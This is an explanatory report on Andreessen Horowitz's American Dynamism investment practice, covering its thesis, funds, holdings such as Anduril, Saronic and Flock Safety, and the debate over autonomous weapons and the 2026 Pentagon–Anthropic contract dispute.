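# Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism practice and its advocacy for military AI

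## What the American Dynamism practice is and how it makes money

American Dynamism is an investment practice within Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. A venture capital firm buys shares in young private companies, mostly with other people's money, and hopes to sell them years later for much more. The practice invests in companies that it believes support the US national interest. a16z lists aerospace, defense, public safety, education, housing, supply chains and manufacturing among the practice's fields.

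Katherine Boyle and David Ulevitch launched the practice in January 2022. As of December 2026, it has two listed general partners, the senior investors who decide what a fund buys and share in its profits. They are Boyle and Connor Love, who joined in July. The practice has raised two funds of its own, which total nearly $1.8 billion according to The Full Ratchet, a venture capital podcast. That figure is the amount outside investors have committed, not the current value of the holdings.

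The practice has always covered more than defense, though defense gets most of the attention. Its launch announcement, *Investing in American Dynamism* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2022), named five companies already in the portfolio, including the weapons maker Anduril; Flock Safety, which sells license plate cameras to police; and Samsara, which puts sensors into industrial equipment. Such companies are linked by the role of government, which may buy from them, compete with them or regulate them closely.

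### The argument of the 2022 essay

Boyle published the thesis behind the practice, *Building American Dynamism* (2022), on the day of the launch. It begins with *The Decadent Society*, a book by the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that came out just before the pandemic. Douthat saw four signs of decline in the West: failing institutions, economic and technological stagnation, falling birth rates and an imitative culture.

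Boyle agrees with Douthat about the institutions. Her main example is the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, which she says damaged the most trusted arm of government, and she adds that schools and the medical establishment lost trust during the pandemic. But she thinks the pessimists were wrong about technology. The six most valuable US companies in 2022 were all technology companies, while none of the top six were in 1996. She argues that companies such as Moderna, Amazon and Zoom made up for what government failed to do during the pandemic.

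She then turns to government, which she calls the last holdout from the software revolution, and blames regulatory capture, special interests and bad incentives. She says startups have already begun to take over public tasks: Uber and Lyft supplement public transport, Palantir helps the intelligence agencies with their data, and private companies have cut the cost of launching rockets. She concludes that founders should try to solve national problems directly, and expect the government to be a customer, a competitor or both.

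Boyle gives three reasons why the time was right. Venture capital had grown large enough to pay for expensive physical products. Talented young people who might once have entered public service were joining startups. And government buyers, tired of using twenty-year-old software at work, had started to want something better.

Boyle's argument is weakest where it infers from the growth of technology companies that they can do the government's work. Apple and Google grew by selling to huge numbers of customers who could go elsewhere, whereas a missile program has one buyer and a citizen cannot switch police departments. Rockets are Boyle's best case, because private companies and public agencies attempted the same job and their results can be compared. But NASA was an early and important customer of SpaceX, so this success owes something to a government that knew what to buy. a16z's gallery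 of American achievements includes the Manhattan Project, the Apollo 11 landing and the internet, and public money funded all three. That history fits an account of capable government working with private engineers at least as well as it fits Boyle's account of startups stepping in for a government that cannot cope.

Boyle's comparison of venture investment with war spending has the same difficulty. She writes that over two decades, US venture-backed companies received roughly $1 trillion, while the War on Terror and the failed attempt to build a state in Afghanistan cost $6 trillion. She attributes the different outcomes to incentives, not the amount invested.

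She gives no source for either figure. The first is at least plausible in scale. It works out at $50 billion a year, and according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds*, US venture firms raised $66.1 billion in 2025, their weakest year since 2017. (Money raised by funds is not quite the same as money paid into companies, so this is only a rough check.)

Even if both figures are exactly right, the comparison works as a complaint about the cost of the wars but is poor evidence that venture investors would have spent the money better on public problems. Venture investors buy shares that may later be resold, while war spending goes to fuel, wages and ammunition, which nobody expects to resell. To show that incentives made the difference, Boyle would need the two systems to have attempted the same task, and no venture fund tried to build a state in Afghanistan. Venture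 capital also hasn't always done well by its own measure. Axios attributes the slump of 2025 mainly to investors who had not got their old money back and would not commit more until they did.

Boyle also separates American Dynamism from "govtech", meaning software that makes existing bureaucracies slightly more efficient, and from ESG, the practice of judging companies on environmental, social and governance standards. In a 2022 interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, Noahpinion's *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*, she also distinguished it from impact investing, where investors may accept lower returns for the sake of a social goal. The practice chooses its fields for patriotic reasons, but its companies are supposed to earn as much as any other venture investment.

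### How the practice began

Boyle covered culture for the Washington Post in the early 2010s and left in 2014 for business school at Stanford. In the summer of 2015 she interned at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, where she worked on defense startups. General Catalyst, another venture firm, hired her after she graduated, and in 2017 she pressed it to invest early in Anduril. By 2021 she was running its investments in companies that serve public needs. She left for a16z late that year, partly because General Catalyst was unwilling to invest in Flock Safety, according to Margaux MacColl of The Information.

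Ulevitch built and sold companies before he became an investor. According to a16z's *David Ulevitch*, he founded EveryDNS, which helped direct internet traffic to the right addresses, and then the security company OpenDNS, which Cisco bought for $635 million in 2015. He then ran Cisco's security business, which had annual revenue of $2.4 billion. He and Boyle met in 2019, when their firms were competing to put more money into Anduril. The firms ended up leading the investment together.

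The founders of a16z describe the practice as a response to a national need. In *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, a 2025 conversation with Ulevitch, Boyle and colleagues, Horowitz recalled that he and Andreessen thought the companies selling missiles and aircraft carriers to the United States were technologically behind the startups they knew, but had no plan to do anything about it. Then Ulevitch told them he wanted to recruit Boyle, an investor, who brought both the idea and the name. Horowitz called the idea an easy sell.

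Andreessen said that his and Horowitz's first company, the web browser maker Netscape, had the Pentagon as a customer, and that he made his first sales call there in 1994. He saw the new practice as a return to a partnership that had broken down. Horowitz dated the low point to Project Maven, a contract to supply AI for military drones. Google withdrew from the contract after its employees protested.

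This is the firm's own account of its motives, given years later on its own publication, with little about the commercial motive, though Andreessen does mention that government work became a very big part of Netscape's business. a16z led an early funding round for the drone maker Skydio in 2016 and first invested in Anduril in 2019. Sourcery's *How Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, & David Ulevitch Started a16z’s American Dynamism* dates the idea for the fund to around 2020, and Boyle's essay came two years after that. The essay was therefore partly a description of investments the firm had already made, though that doesn't make it wrong.

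### Who leads it now

Boyle and Ulevitch led the practice for most of its life, but as of December 2026 it is less clear who leads it. In March, *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind* (Hoffman, 2026) still described Ulevitch as the partner who runs the fund, and in July Ulevitch wrote the post that welcomed Love. But the practice's team page now lists only Boyle and Love as general partners.

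The firm's individual profiles do not match that list. In November 2026 Ulevitch's profile still said he led the practice, and a16z's profile *Erin Price-Wright* still listed Price-Wright, a former Palantir product head who invests in robotics, energy and manufacturing, as a general partner on the team. a16z does not explain the mismatch in either place. The two may have moved toward the firm's newer hardware fund, but that is a guess, and it is just as plausible that the profiles are out of date or the team list is incomplete. Boyle, who launched the practice with Ulevitch, is clearly still on the team.

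Ulevitch's *Connor Love* (2026) describes Love as a West Point graduate and former Army captain who put off business school in 2019 to deploy to northern Iraq, then spent six years investing in defense, space and manufacturing startups. The practice also takes on advisers who have worked in government, including retired general Bryan Fenton. a16z's *Welcome General (R) Bryan P. Fenton* argues that founders need guidance from people who understand both the customer and the mission.

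### The funds

The practice got its first dedicated fund in April 2024, when a16z raised $7.2 billion across several funds and set aside $600 million for American Dynamism. In *Why Are We Here?*, Horowitz (2026) announced in January that the firm had raised more than $15 billion, including $1.176 billion for American Dynamism, nearly twice the earlier amount. The practice's share of the total was about 8% both times, so its second fund was larger because a16z raised more overall.

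a16z has also invested in the field outside these two funds. It was buying shares in Anduril and Skydio years before the practice had a fund, so that money must have come from elsewhere in the firm.

In August 2026, a16z launched the Machine Age Fund, a separate $1.1 billion fund for the physical equipment that AI runs on. It covers chips, memory, networking and data centers, as well as robots and AI appliances for the home. The fund does not count toward the American Dynamism total, but the two overlap, and a robotics or power company could plausibly get money from either. The Next Web's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* lists Ulevitch among the five partners who signed the launch announcement. Price-Wright led the investment in Heron Power, one of the hardware companies that a16z cites as a forerunner of the fund.

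*The American Dynamism 50* is a16z's annual list of fifty technology companies that the firm considers important to the national interest. For one edition, the firm chose only companies that use AI.

### How a defense investor gets paid

A venture fund is a partnership that typically lasts about ten years. Pension funds, university endowments and other outside investors, known as limited partners, promise the money, and the general partners choose which companies to invest in. Venture firms usually collect a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund and keep around 20% of any profit, though a16z's terms may differ.

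Startups rarely pay dividends, so a fund receives little cash from a company until it lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it. Many startups fail before either happens. The few that succeed have to cover the losses on the rest, so venture investors look for companies that could become very large and have little interest in ones likely to be only modestly successful.

An illustrative calculation shows how large. The figures are assumptions, apart from the size of the fund. Suppose the $1.176 billion fund aims to return three times its money, and owns 10% of each of its companies when they are sold:

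- The fund must collect 3 × $1.176 billion, or about $3.5 billion.
- If that is a tenth of what the companies are worth, together they must be worth about $35 billion.

For the limited partners to triple their money after a16z keeps 20% of the profit, the companies must be worth about $41 billion, up from $35 billion before the firm's share. If buyers will pay five times a company's annual sales, reaching even $35 billion would take combined sales of $7 billion a year, and buyers would have to believe that those sales will last.

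For a company that makes weapons, that belief depends largely on the Pentagon. A startup can win a research grant or a trial order and still have no business two years later. It needs a program of record, a purchase with its own continuing line in the defense budget. Most of the big programs belong to the primes, large established contractors such as Lockheed Martin that sell major weapons directly to the Pentagon.

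Boyle told Noahpinion in 2022 that the Pentagon should pick some big winners and give them production contracts and programs of record. She compared it to a careless seed investor handing out "little door prizes". Defense officials liked to say that they had funded 2,500 technology companies through small business grants, but she couldn't think of 25 that were growing into major defense companies. She said procurement officers were as frustrated as anyone, since nobody won promotion by taking a chance on a startup. She feared that private capital and the best software talent would go elsewhere if the contracts did not come within eighteen months.

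Capital did not leave a16z, which raised its first American Dynamism fund about two years later and a bigger one after that. In his post on Love, Ulevitch wrote that serving the country and earning extraordinary returns "reinforce each other". That is true when the Pentagon buys a startup's product because it is the best available. But the fund makes the same profit on a lasting contract for a mediocre product, so a16z has a financial interest in how the Pentagon buys as well as in what its companies build.

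In 2022 Boyle said that she and her colleagues were not lobbying but wanted to teach officials how startups work. She said existing law already allowed the Pentagon to buy from startups, and that the obstacle was the Pentagon's culture. By January 2026 Horowitz was describing a larger task, writing that America would probably lose its lead in technology if a16z failed "to push the policies of the country in the right direction".

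## Three investments: Anduril, Saronic and Flock Safety

Defense startups raised more money in the first five months of 2026 than in any previous full year. According to Crunchbase totals in Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026), startups in military, national security and law enforcement work raised $1.6 billion in 2020, $9.6 billion in 2025 and more than $14.6 billion from January to May 2026. Anduril raised about a third of the 2026 total in a round that a16z co-led.

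a16z's other holdings in the field range from software to factories. Shield AI, which a16z backed in 2017, makes Hivemind, a program that flies aircraft without GPS. Hadrian runs automated factories that make precision parts for weapons and aerospace companies, and a16z co-led a $90 million round in it in 2022. ProPublica reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon was considering lending Hadrian $15 billion, almost twice what the company is worth.

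### Anduril

Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus virtual reality headset, started Anduril in 2017 with four co-founders. One of them, Trae Stephens, had left Palantir for Founders Fund, which provided Anduril's first funding. Another, Brian Schimpf, came from Palantir and is now chief executive. In September 2019, a16z and General Catalyst led a $120 million round that valued Anduril at just over $1 billion. Boyle has held a seat on Anduril's board, and a16z invested again in 2020, 2021 and 2026.

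Anduril's first product was a surveillance tower for the Mexican border. It now also sells drones, cruise missiles, an unmanned fighter jet called Fury and a robot submarine called Ghost Shark. Nearly all of them connect to Lattice, the software at the center of the business.

Lattice combines raw detections from different sensors. A tower's radar might pick up something moving two miles away while its camera captures a blurred shape in the same direction. If the software determines that both sensors have found the same object, it merges the detections into a track, a running record of where the object is and where it is heading. A classifier trained on example images labels the track as a person, a vehicle or a drone. The user sees the track on a map, on a laptop or phone, and can send a machine to take a closer look.

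In a 2020 exercise at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, Lattice tracked simulated Russian cruise missiles and alerted its users. After a user tagged a missile as hostile, the software suggested possible responses.

Some of Anduril's weapons need less input from the operator. The Anvil interceptor uses computer vision to find an enemy drone and rams it on command. The operator of Bolt-M, a small drone that carries explosives, can pick a target and an angle of attack and leave the rest to the drone. The operator has approved the target but may have no part in the last moments of the attack, when a civilian could walk into view.

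Speed and staffing both put pressure on that approval. Tech Times writes that Anduril describes Lattice as working faster than human decision loops, which is much of its appeal against drone swarms. Schimpf (2023) told Congress in *Statement of Brian Schimpf* that a manually piloted drone can need a crew of a dozen, and that autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to sense, navigate or choose actions without step-by-step control, can reverse that ratio. An operator who oversees a dozen drones has less time to check each one, and will often be checking Lattice's label against a picture that Lattice also supplied.

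Other companies can plug their own sensors and weapons into Lattice. In an Army exercise in spring 2026, firms new to the system connected their equipment within hours, according to Tech Times. This is useful to the Army and good for Anduril's business, because a customer whose equipment all runs through Lattice will find it hard to switch.

In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril a ten-year contract for Lattice worth up to $20 billion, though it may spend far less. In June the Air Force awarded both Anduril and General Atomics production contracts for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters (Aviation Week, *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*, 2026). A Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion followed in October. Anduril delivered its first Ghost Shark to the Royal Australian Navy in November 2025.

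In February 2025 Anduril took over the Army's augmented reality goggles program from Microsoft. The Army had once planned to order as many as 121,000 sets. After the takeover, it decided to field none of the 10,000 already made and turned the effort into a new prototype program. Anduril inherited most of the program's problems, but they still show that planned orders do not always become sales.

Anduril's revenue doubled to $2.2 billion in 2025, according to a letter from Schimpf to investors quoted in Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026). Its valuation grew faster, from $30.5 billion in June 2025 to $61 billion in May 2026 and about $90 billion in October, when the company let employees sell some of their shares. Dina (2026) reports in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* that the sale was capped at about $1.3 billion, so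 the latest valuation is based on trades in at most 1.5% of the company.

At $90 billion, Anduril is worth about 41 times its 2025 revenue. If investors eventually valued it at only five times annual sales, the company would need to sell $18 billion a year to keep that valuation, about eight times its 2025 revenue. The Army contract makes such growth imaginable, but even if the Army spent the full $20 billion, the contract would bring in only $2 billion a year.

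#### Test failures and the war in Ukraine

In November 2025 two news organizations reported failures in several Anduril products. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* drew on an Air Force summary of tests in Florida that month, when one Altius drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground and another spiraled down soon afterwards. Reuters also verified a video from a January 2025 Army exercise in Germany that showed a Ghost helicopter drone spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers.

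*Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, published by The Daily Upside, summarizes Wall Street Journal findings that bear more directly on Lattice. In a Navy exercise in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut themselves down to idle because they were not following instructions. A safety feature should do this in a test, but in a battle it would leave the boats easy targets.

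The reports from Ukraine are the most worrying because jamming there is constant and the enemy chooses the conditions. Anduril has supplied Ukraine with hundreds of drones since 2022, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It sent about 40 Ghost drones early in the war, and four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius in 2024 because the drones lost contact and missed their targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*.

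Anduril replied that these were isolated examples among hundreds of tests and that failure is an intended part of development. It said everyone had trouble with jamming at the start of the war and that the improved Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023, had fixed the earlier problems.

This is a fair defense of the crashes in Florida. A company that never crashes a prototype is probably testing too gently, and the two crashes are little evidence of the failure rate, since Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed in all. The defense is weaker for Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones in combat and Anduril was already calling Altius battle-ready.

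Britain's Defence Ministry, however, told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with the Altius drones it had recently received. Luckey has said that Altius destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but outsiders can't check this because Ukraine's armed forces treat such information as secret. Sales aren't conclusive evidence of performance either, since the Pentagon announced a further Altius purchase of up to $50 million on the day of the Air Force test.

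### Saronic

Saronic, founded in Texas in 2022, builds boats that sail without a crew. The smallest of its main models is the 24-foot Corsair. *Saronic Launches 52-Foot 'Mirage' Autonomous Vessel as Production Ramps Up* (Schuler, 2026) describes a mid-sized boat for military and commercial customers. The 180-foot Marauder can carry 150 metric tons of cargo or equipment for up to 5,400 nautical miles.

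The software steers, keeps clear of other ships and coordinates with other Saronic boats. It can also detect and follow traffic using cameras and other sensors that give off no signal, instead of active radar, which could reveal the boat's location to an enemy.

a16z led a $175 million round in Saronic in July 2024, three months after the American Dynamism practice got its first fund. Saronic closed another very large round in 2026. It has expensive plans, including a shipyard in Brownsville, Texas, that will cost more than $3 billion and should open in 2028.

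Saronic's main customer is the Navy. The company holds a production contract worth more than $400 million for Corsair, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). For larger vessels, the Navy instead invited seven companies, including the established shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, to bring vessels for sea trials, and said that those that passed could receive production orders.

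Saronic said that Marauder completed more than 140 test scenarios over eight days without a failure. Saronic won a production contract in September but did not disclose its value or the number of ships (Schuler, 2026, *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*). The price is fixed, so Saronic must pay for any cost overruns. By June it was already building three more hulls, before it knew whether the Navy would buy them. This is close to what Boyle promised in her essay, that private investors would pay for physical products at their own risk.

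Earlier in September Saronic had also won work on conventional landing craft, and in November the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose it to develop a vessel that carries supplies to scattered Marines. Bahtic (2026), in *Saronic to develop autonomous logistics vessel for US Marine Corps*, gives the company's figures of more than 350,000 nautical miles and 55,000 hours of operation for its autonomy software. Without a count of breakdowns or human interventions, these totals don't measure how reliable the boats are. In 2025 a Saronic boat and a competitor's boat collided during a Navy test off California.

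On July 12, 2026, US forces used Corsair in combat, sending three into Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz, where they exploded against a submarine and ship maintenance facility. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, called the attack the first American use of sea drones in combat (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*). A month earlier, a Navy-operated Corsair had picked up two Army aviators whose Apache helicopter crashed off Oman.

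The strike is better evidence than any trial that the boats can reach a defended target, although the claim that it succeeded comes from the military itself. It is weaker evidence about the AI, because the 25-second video Central Command released shows the boats approaching and hitting the pier but cannot show whether software or a distant operator was steering.

### Three years against thirty

a16z offers both companies as proof that startups now win major government programs quickly. In a16z's *American Dynamism Summit 2026* (2026), the firm wrote that the older primes once needed nearly 30 years to reach their first $100 million program. Anduril, it continued, won its first program of record in three years, and Saronic did so in under three. It gave no source for any of these figures.

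The comparison uses two different milestones, a $100 million program and a program of record, which has a continuing place in a budget but may be small. a16z doesn't name Anduril's program, but the date suggests it means the border towers. In July 2020, three years after Anduril's founding, US Customs and Border Protection signed a five-year, $25 million contract with the company, and it added $36 million in September. If a16z means that program, the two orders together fell well short of $100 million, and the customer was not the Pentagon.

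Saronic is the better example. Its Corsair contract, worth more than $400 million, easily passes the size test, although a production contract is not the same as a budget line.

The 30-year figure is also a problem because a dollar used to buy much more. Boeing started in 1916. In the late 1930s the entire US military spent roughly $1 billion a year, so a $100 million program would have taken about a tenth of the budget. In 1940, $100 million was worth more than $2 billion in today's money. Even with very fast buyers, an aircraft maker of that period could have waited until the Second World War for a program that large. a16z doesn't say that it adjusted for prices, and unless it did, much of the gap reflects inflation and the growth of the defense budget.

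The choice of companies also skews a16z's statement that its companies now reach milestones such as a $100 million program in under five years. Suppose investors start ten defense companies in 2021, and two of them win such a program by 2026. Those two must have done it within five years, so their average will look excellent even if the other eight take twenty years or go bankrupt. In the small print below the article, a16z acknowledges that the companies it mentions do not represent all of its investments.

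The older primes are also survivors, so both sides of the comparison leave out failures. But only the young companies are subject to a cutoff that excludes slow growers. A fair test would count how many of the defense startups founded in a given year reached $100 million in government sales within five years. Boyle complained in 2022 that so few government-funded startups were growing into major defense companies, which suggests that the share would be small.

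Part of the claim still holds. Saronic had a boat in combat about four years after its founding, which is very fast for a weapons maker. But the figures cannot show that a typical startup has a good chance of doing the same.

### Flock Safety

Flock Safety sells cameras to police departments, neighborhood associations and businesses. a16z led a $150 million round in the company in 2021 and a $275 million round in 2025 that valued it at $7.5 billion. Ulevitch sits on its board.

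A Flock camera stands beside a road and photographs each passing car. Software reads the license plate and records the make, color and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, so police can search for "a white pickup with a ladder rack" when no witness saw the plate number. If a plate is on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles, the system alerts officers within seconds. Flock normally deletes the records after 30 days.

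Flock's power comes more from data sharing between police departments than from the cameras themselves. A department can open its records to other departments anywhere in the country and search theirs in return, and one query can cover tens of thousands of cameras. This helps detectives find suspects who have driven to other states, but it also lets officers trace the movements of people in towns they have never visited.

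Flock has said that its technology helps solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. Its employees produced that estimate from data that police customers supplied, and officers might have solved some of those cases without the cameras. Cynthia Lum and colleagues published an independent randomized trial in 2011 in which police patrolled crime hot spots in two Virginia jurisdictions with plate readers mounted on their cars. They found no general fall in crime. The trial does not refute Flock's claim, because solving crimes is a separate benefit from deterring them and fixed cameras that cover a whole city might do better, but cities should ask for more evidence than the company's estimate.

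The disputes are mostly about who searches Flock's national network and why. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had searched it for immigration enforcement, though US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no contract of its own with the company. The same month it reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. That August, Illinois's secretary of state said Flock had given US border officials access to Illinois records in breach of state law.

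Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged pilot programs with federal agencies and paused them. The company said that its customers own their data and decide whom to share it with. It also introduced a filter in Illinois to block searches when the stated reason is immigration or abortion. The filter works only if officers state their reason honestly, because a search labeled "investigation" would go through. By then, some cities had become dissatisfied with Flock. Austin let its contract lapse in the summer of 2025, and the Illinois towns of Evanston and Oak Park ended theirs in August.

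Flock's planned partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, also caused a dispute. The partnership would have let police who use Flock ask Ring owners for their video. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Ring advertised a tool for finding lost dogs, which many viewers saw as a neighborhood surveillance network. The companies canceled the partnership within days, before it had started.

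Ulevitch argues that communities should decide democratically whether to use the cameras. He told Hoffman that some places will decide they don't want crime and will accept license plate readers as a tradeoff, with oversight from elected leaders and the law. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to ban the cameras everywhere, and the cities that canceled show that voters do have a say. It works less well when agencies elsewhere can search a town's records. A town that accepts cameras to catch car thieves has not necessarily agreed to let a sheriff a thousand miles away follow its residents. The Illinois legislature had passed a law limiting such sharing, but border officials got access to the records anyway.

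## The case for military AI and faster Pentagon buying

In 2017, Boyle wrote a 16-page memo on just war theory when she wanted General Catalyst to put $2 million into Anduril's first funding round. The theory, which Catholic thinkers did much to shape, concerns when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. It requires soldiers to aim only at military targets (discrimination) and to avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain they expect (proportionality).

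Boyle returned to the subject in July 2026, in a Washington Post article with Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens. They argue that rivals will build AI weapons whatever the United States does, that precise weapons save lives, and that a strong military deters war. Boyle has also argued for years that the Pentagon has to change how it buys if it wants startups to supply such weapons.

### Rivals, precision and deterrence

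At a conference in 2024, Boyle said that Russia and China have no problem making their best people work on weapons. Mathews (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz defense tech investor Katherine Boyle says 'Ukraine changed everything'*, also quotes her as saying that one company had told her Xi Jinping was setting its product strategy. In its 2026 summit article, a16z wrote that China now leads in 57 of 64 critical technologies and the United States in only 7. It gave no source, but the figures match a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that counts highly cited research papers. China's lead in papers is a warning about the future, but it doesn't mean China leads in working weapons.

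Charles Camosy, a moral theologian who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts in the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026) that the United States may lose ground to rivals if it refuses to build them. But he says some acts, such as the bombing of Dresden, are wrong even when they achieve a military goal, and he cites landmines as a problem that diplomacy addressed. That precedent has weakened. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it because they fear Russia.

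Even so, the argument about rivals does not fully support Boyle and Stephens's position. If Russia fields autonomous drones, the United States has good reason to build jammers, interceptors and cheap drones of its own. But it has reason to let machines choose human targets only if a person would take too long to decide, which may be true against a swarm but is much less likely for a planned strike on a building.

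Stephens describes autonomy as part of a long move toward discrimination between targets in war, according to Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory*. Another Anduril co-founder has asked what moral high ground there is in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. This is a good reply to anyone who would ban smart weapons but keep dumb ones. But a guided missile can be precise even when a person picks its target, so the argument supports autonomy only where software also identifies targets better than people do.

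Fewer deaths per strike may not mean fewer deaths overall. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, finds that AI has significantly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran. If better targeting halved the civilian deaths per strike but the military carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

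Boyle told the 2024 conference that the aim was to make sure "the war of the future doesn't happen". New weapons may well deter an attack, but they can also make war more likely. NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, lists a lower threshold for war among the main worries about autonomous weapons, since leaders may be more willing to fight when they risk fewer of their own soldiers. New weapons could also create a security dilemma, in which one country arms for defense and its rivals feel less safe and rush out weapons of their own.

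A chatbot's error nearly led the US military to attack a Chinese ship, according to CNN reporting cited by Reason. An official at US Special Operations Command had used the chatbot to write a report about the ship carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. People caught the error in time, but they would have had less time to do so if software had also controlled the response.

### Human judgment and current policy

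In a March 2026 court brief, Camosy and 13 other scholars object to autonomous weapons on principle (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They argue that a just war requires a person to judge whether each use of force is proportionate and spares civilians. They say this judgment takes practical wisdom, which is more than pattern matching. On their view, using an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

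So Boyle and her Catholic critics start from the same tradition and disagree about what its rules are for. If the rules exist to protect civilians, a good enough test record could justify the weapon. If they also require a human being to make the judgment, no test record could. (Pope Leo may reject the starting point altogether. Albert and Wiley (2026), in *Balancing Morality and Lethality in Military AI*, discuss his first encyclical, which denounced centuries of Church teaching on just wars.)

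The theologians' argument is most convincing for a weapon that spends hours searching a city. It is less convincing for drones that an officer sends against a column of tanks in an empty desert, because the officer has already judged who is there and what the attack is worth.

Critics also fear a "responsibility gap", where a machine kills the wrong people and nobody can fairly be blamed. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) replies that artillery, bombers and long-range missiles had already distanced soldiers from the people they kill, and that AI continues this trend without changing the morality of war. The duty to answer for a strike is the same, but a commander may never learn why software mistook a van for a missile launcher, whereas an artillery officer can usually find out why a shell went astray.

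Law professor Regan and philosopher Davidovic offer a more practical standard in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*. They argue that before a state deploys these weapons, it must test them rigorously, decide carefully which tasks to give them, and avoid pushing rivals into deploying untested systems. A supporter of Anduril could accept these requirements, though meeting them would slow the company down.

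US policy on autonomous weapons is looser than many people assume. *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War*, from the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center, describes human responsibility for authorizing deadly force as the military's stated policy. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. It also requires realistic testing and, for most weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency.

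A bipartisan bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would go further. According to Camosy, it would require meaningful human control and, for five years, checking AI-selected targets against a source that doesn't use AI. It was still a proposal when he wrote in August 2026.

### Anthropic and the question of who decides

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, fought over whether a developer may set its own limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

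Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days.

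President Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these actions in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the government's record for them "slim".

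Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on all but one claim and called the designation unconstitutional retaliation. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under the other law. The judges disagreed about intent, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes the decision. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, said Congress wrote the law to stop deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors".

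Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, but the exclusion remains in force for now. The company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

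Ulevitch sided with the Pentagon on the underlying argument. He told Hoffman in March that he couldn't imagine putting himself in Amodei's position, and didn't want to be the person officials call before they press the enter button. "But I also don't have a God complex," he added. He would leave the decision to elected leaders, as he would with license plate cameras, and he wants the people who serve the country to have the best tools.

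The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, gives a practical version of this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology puts operations at risk even if it has no wish to sabotage them. This argument is persuasive when applied to a company that might cut off its software during a battle.

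Ulevitch's principle is less persuasive about limits that both sides can read in a contract beforehand. The Pentagon could have turned down Anthropic's terms and bought from someone else. The principle explains why officials should make that choice, but not why they should punish the company for its answer.

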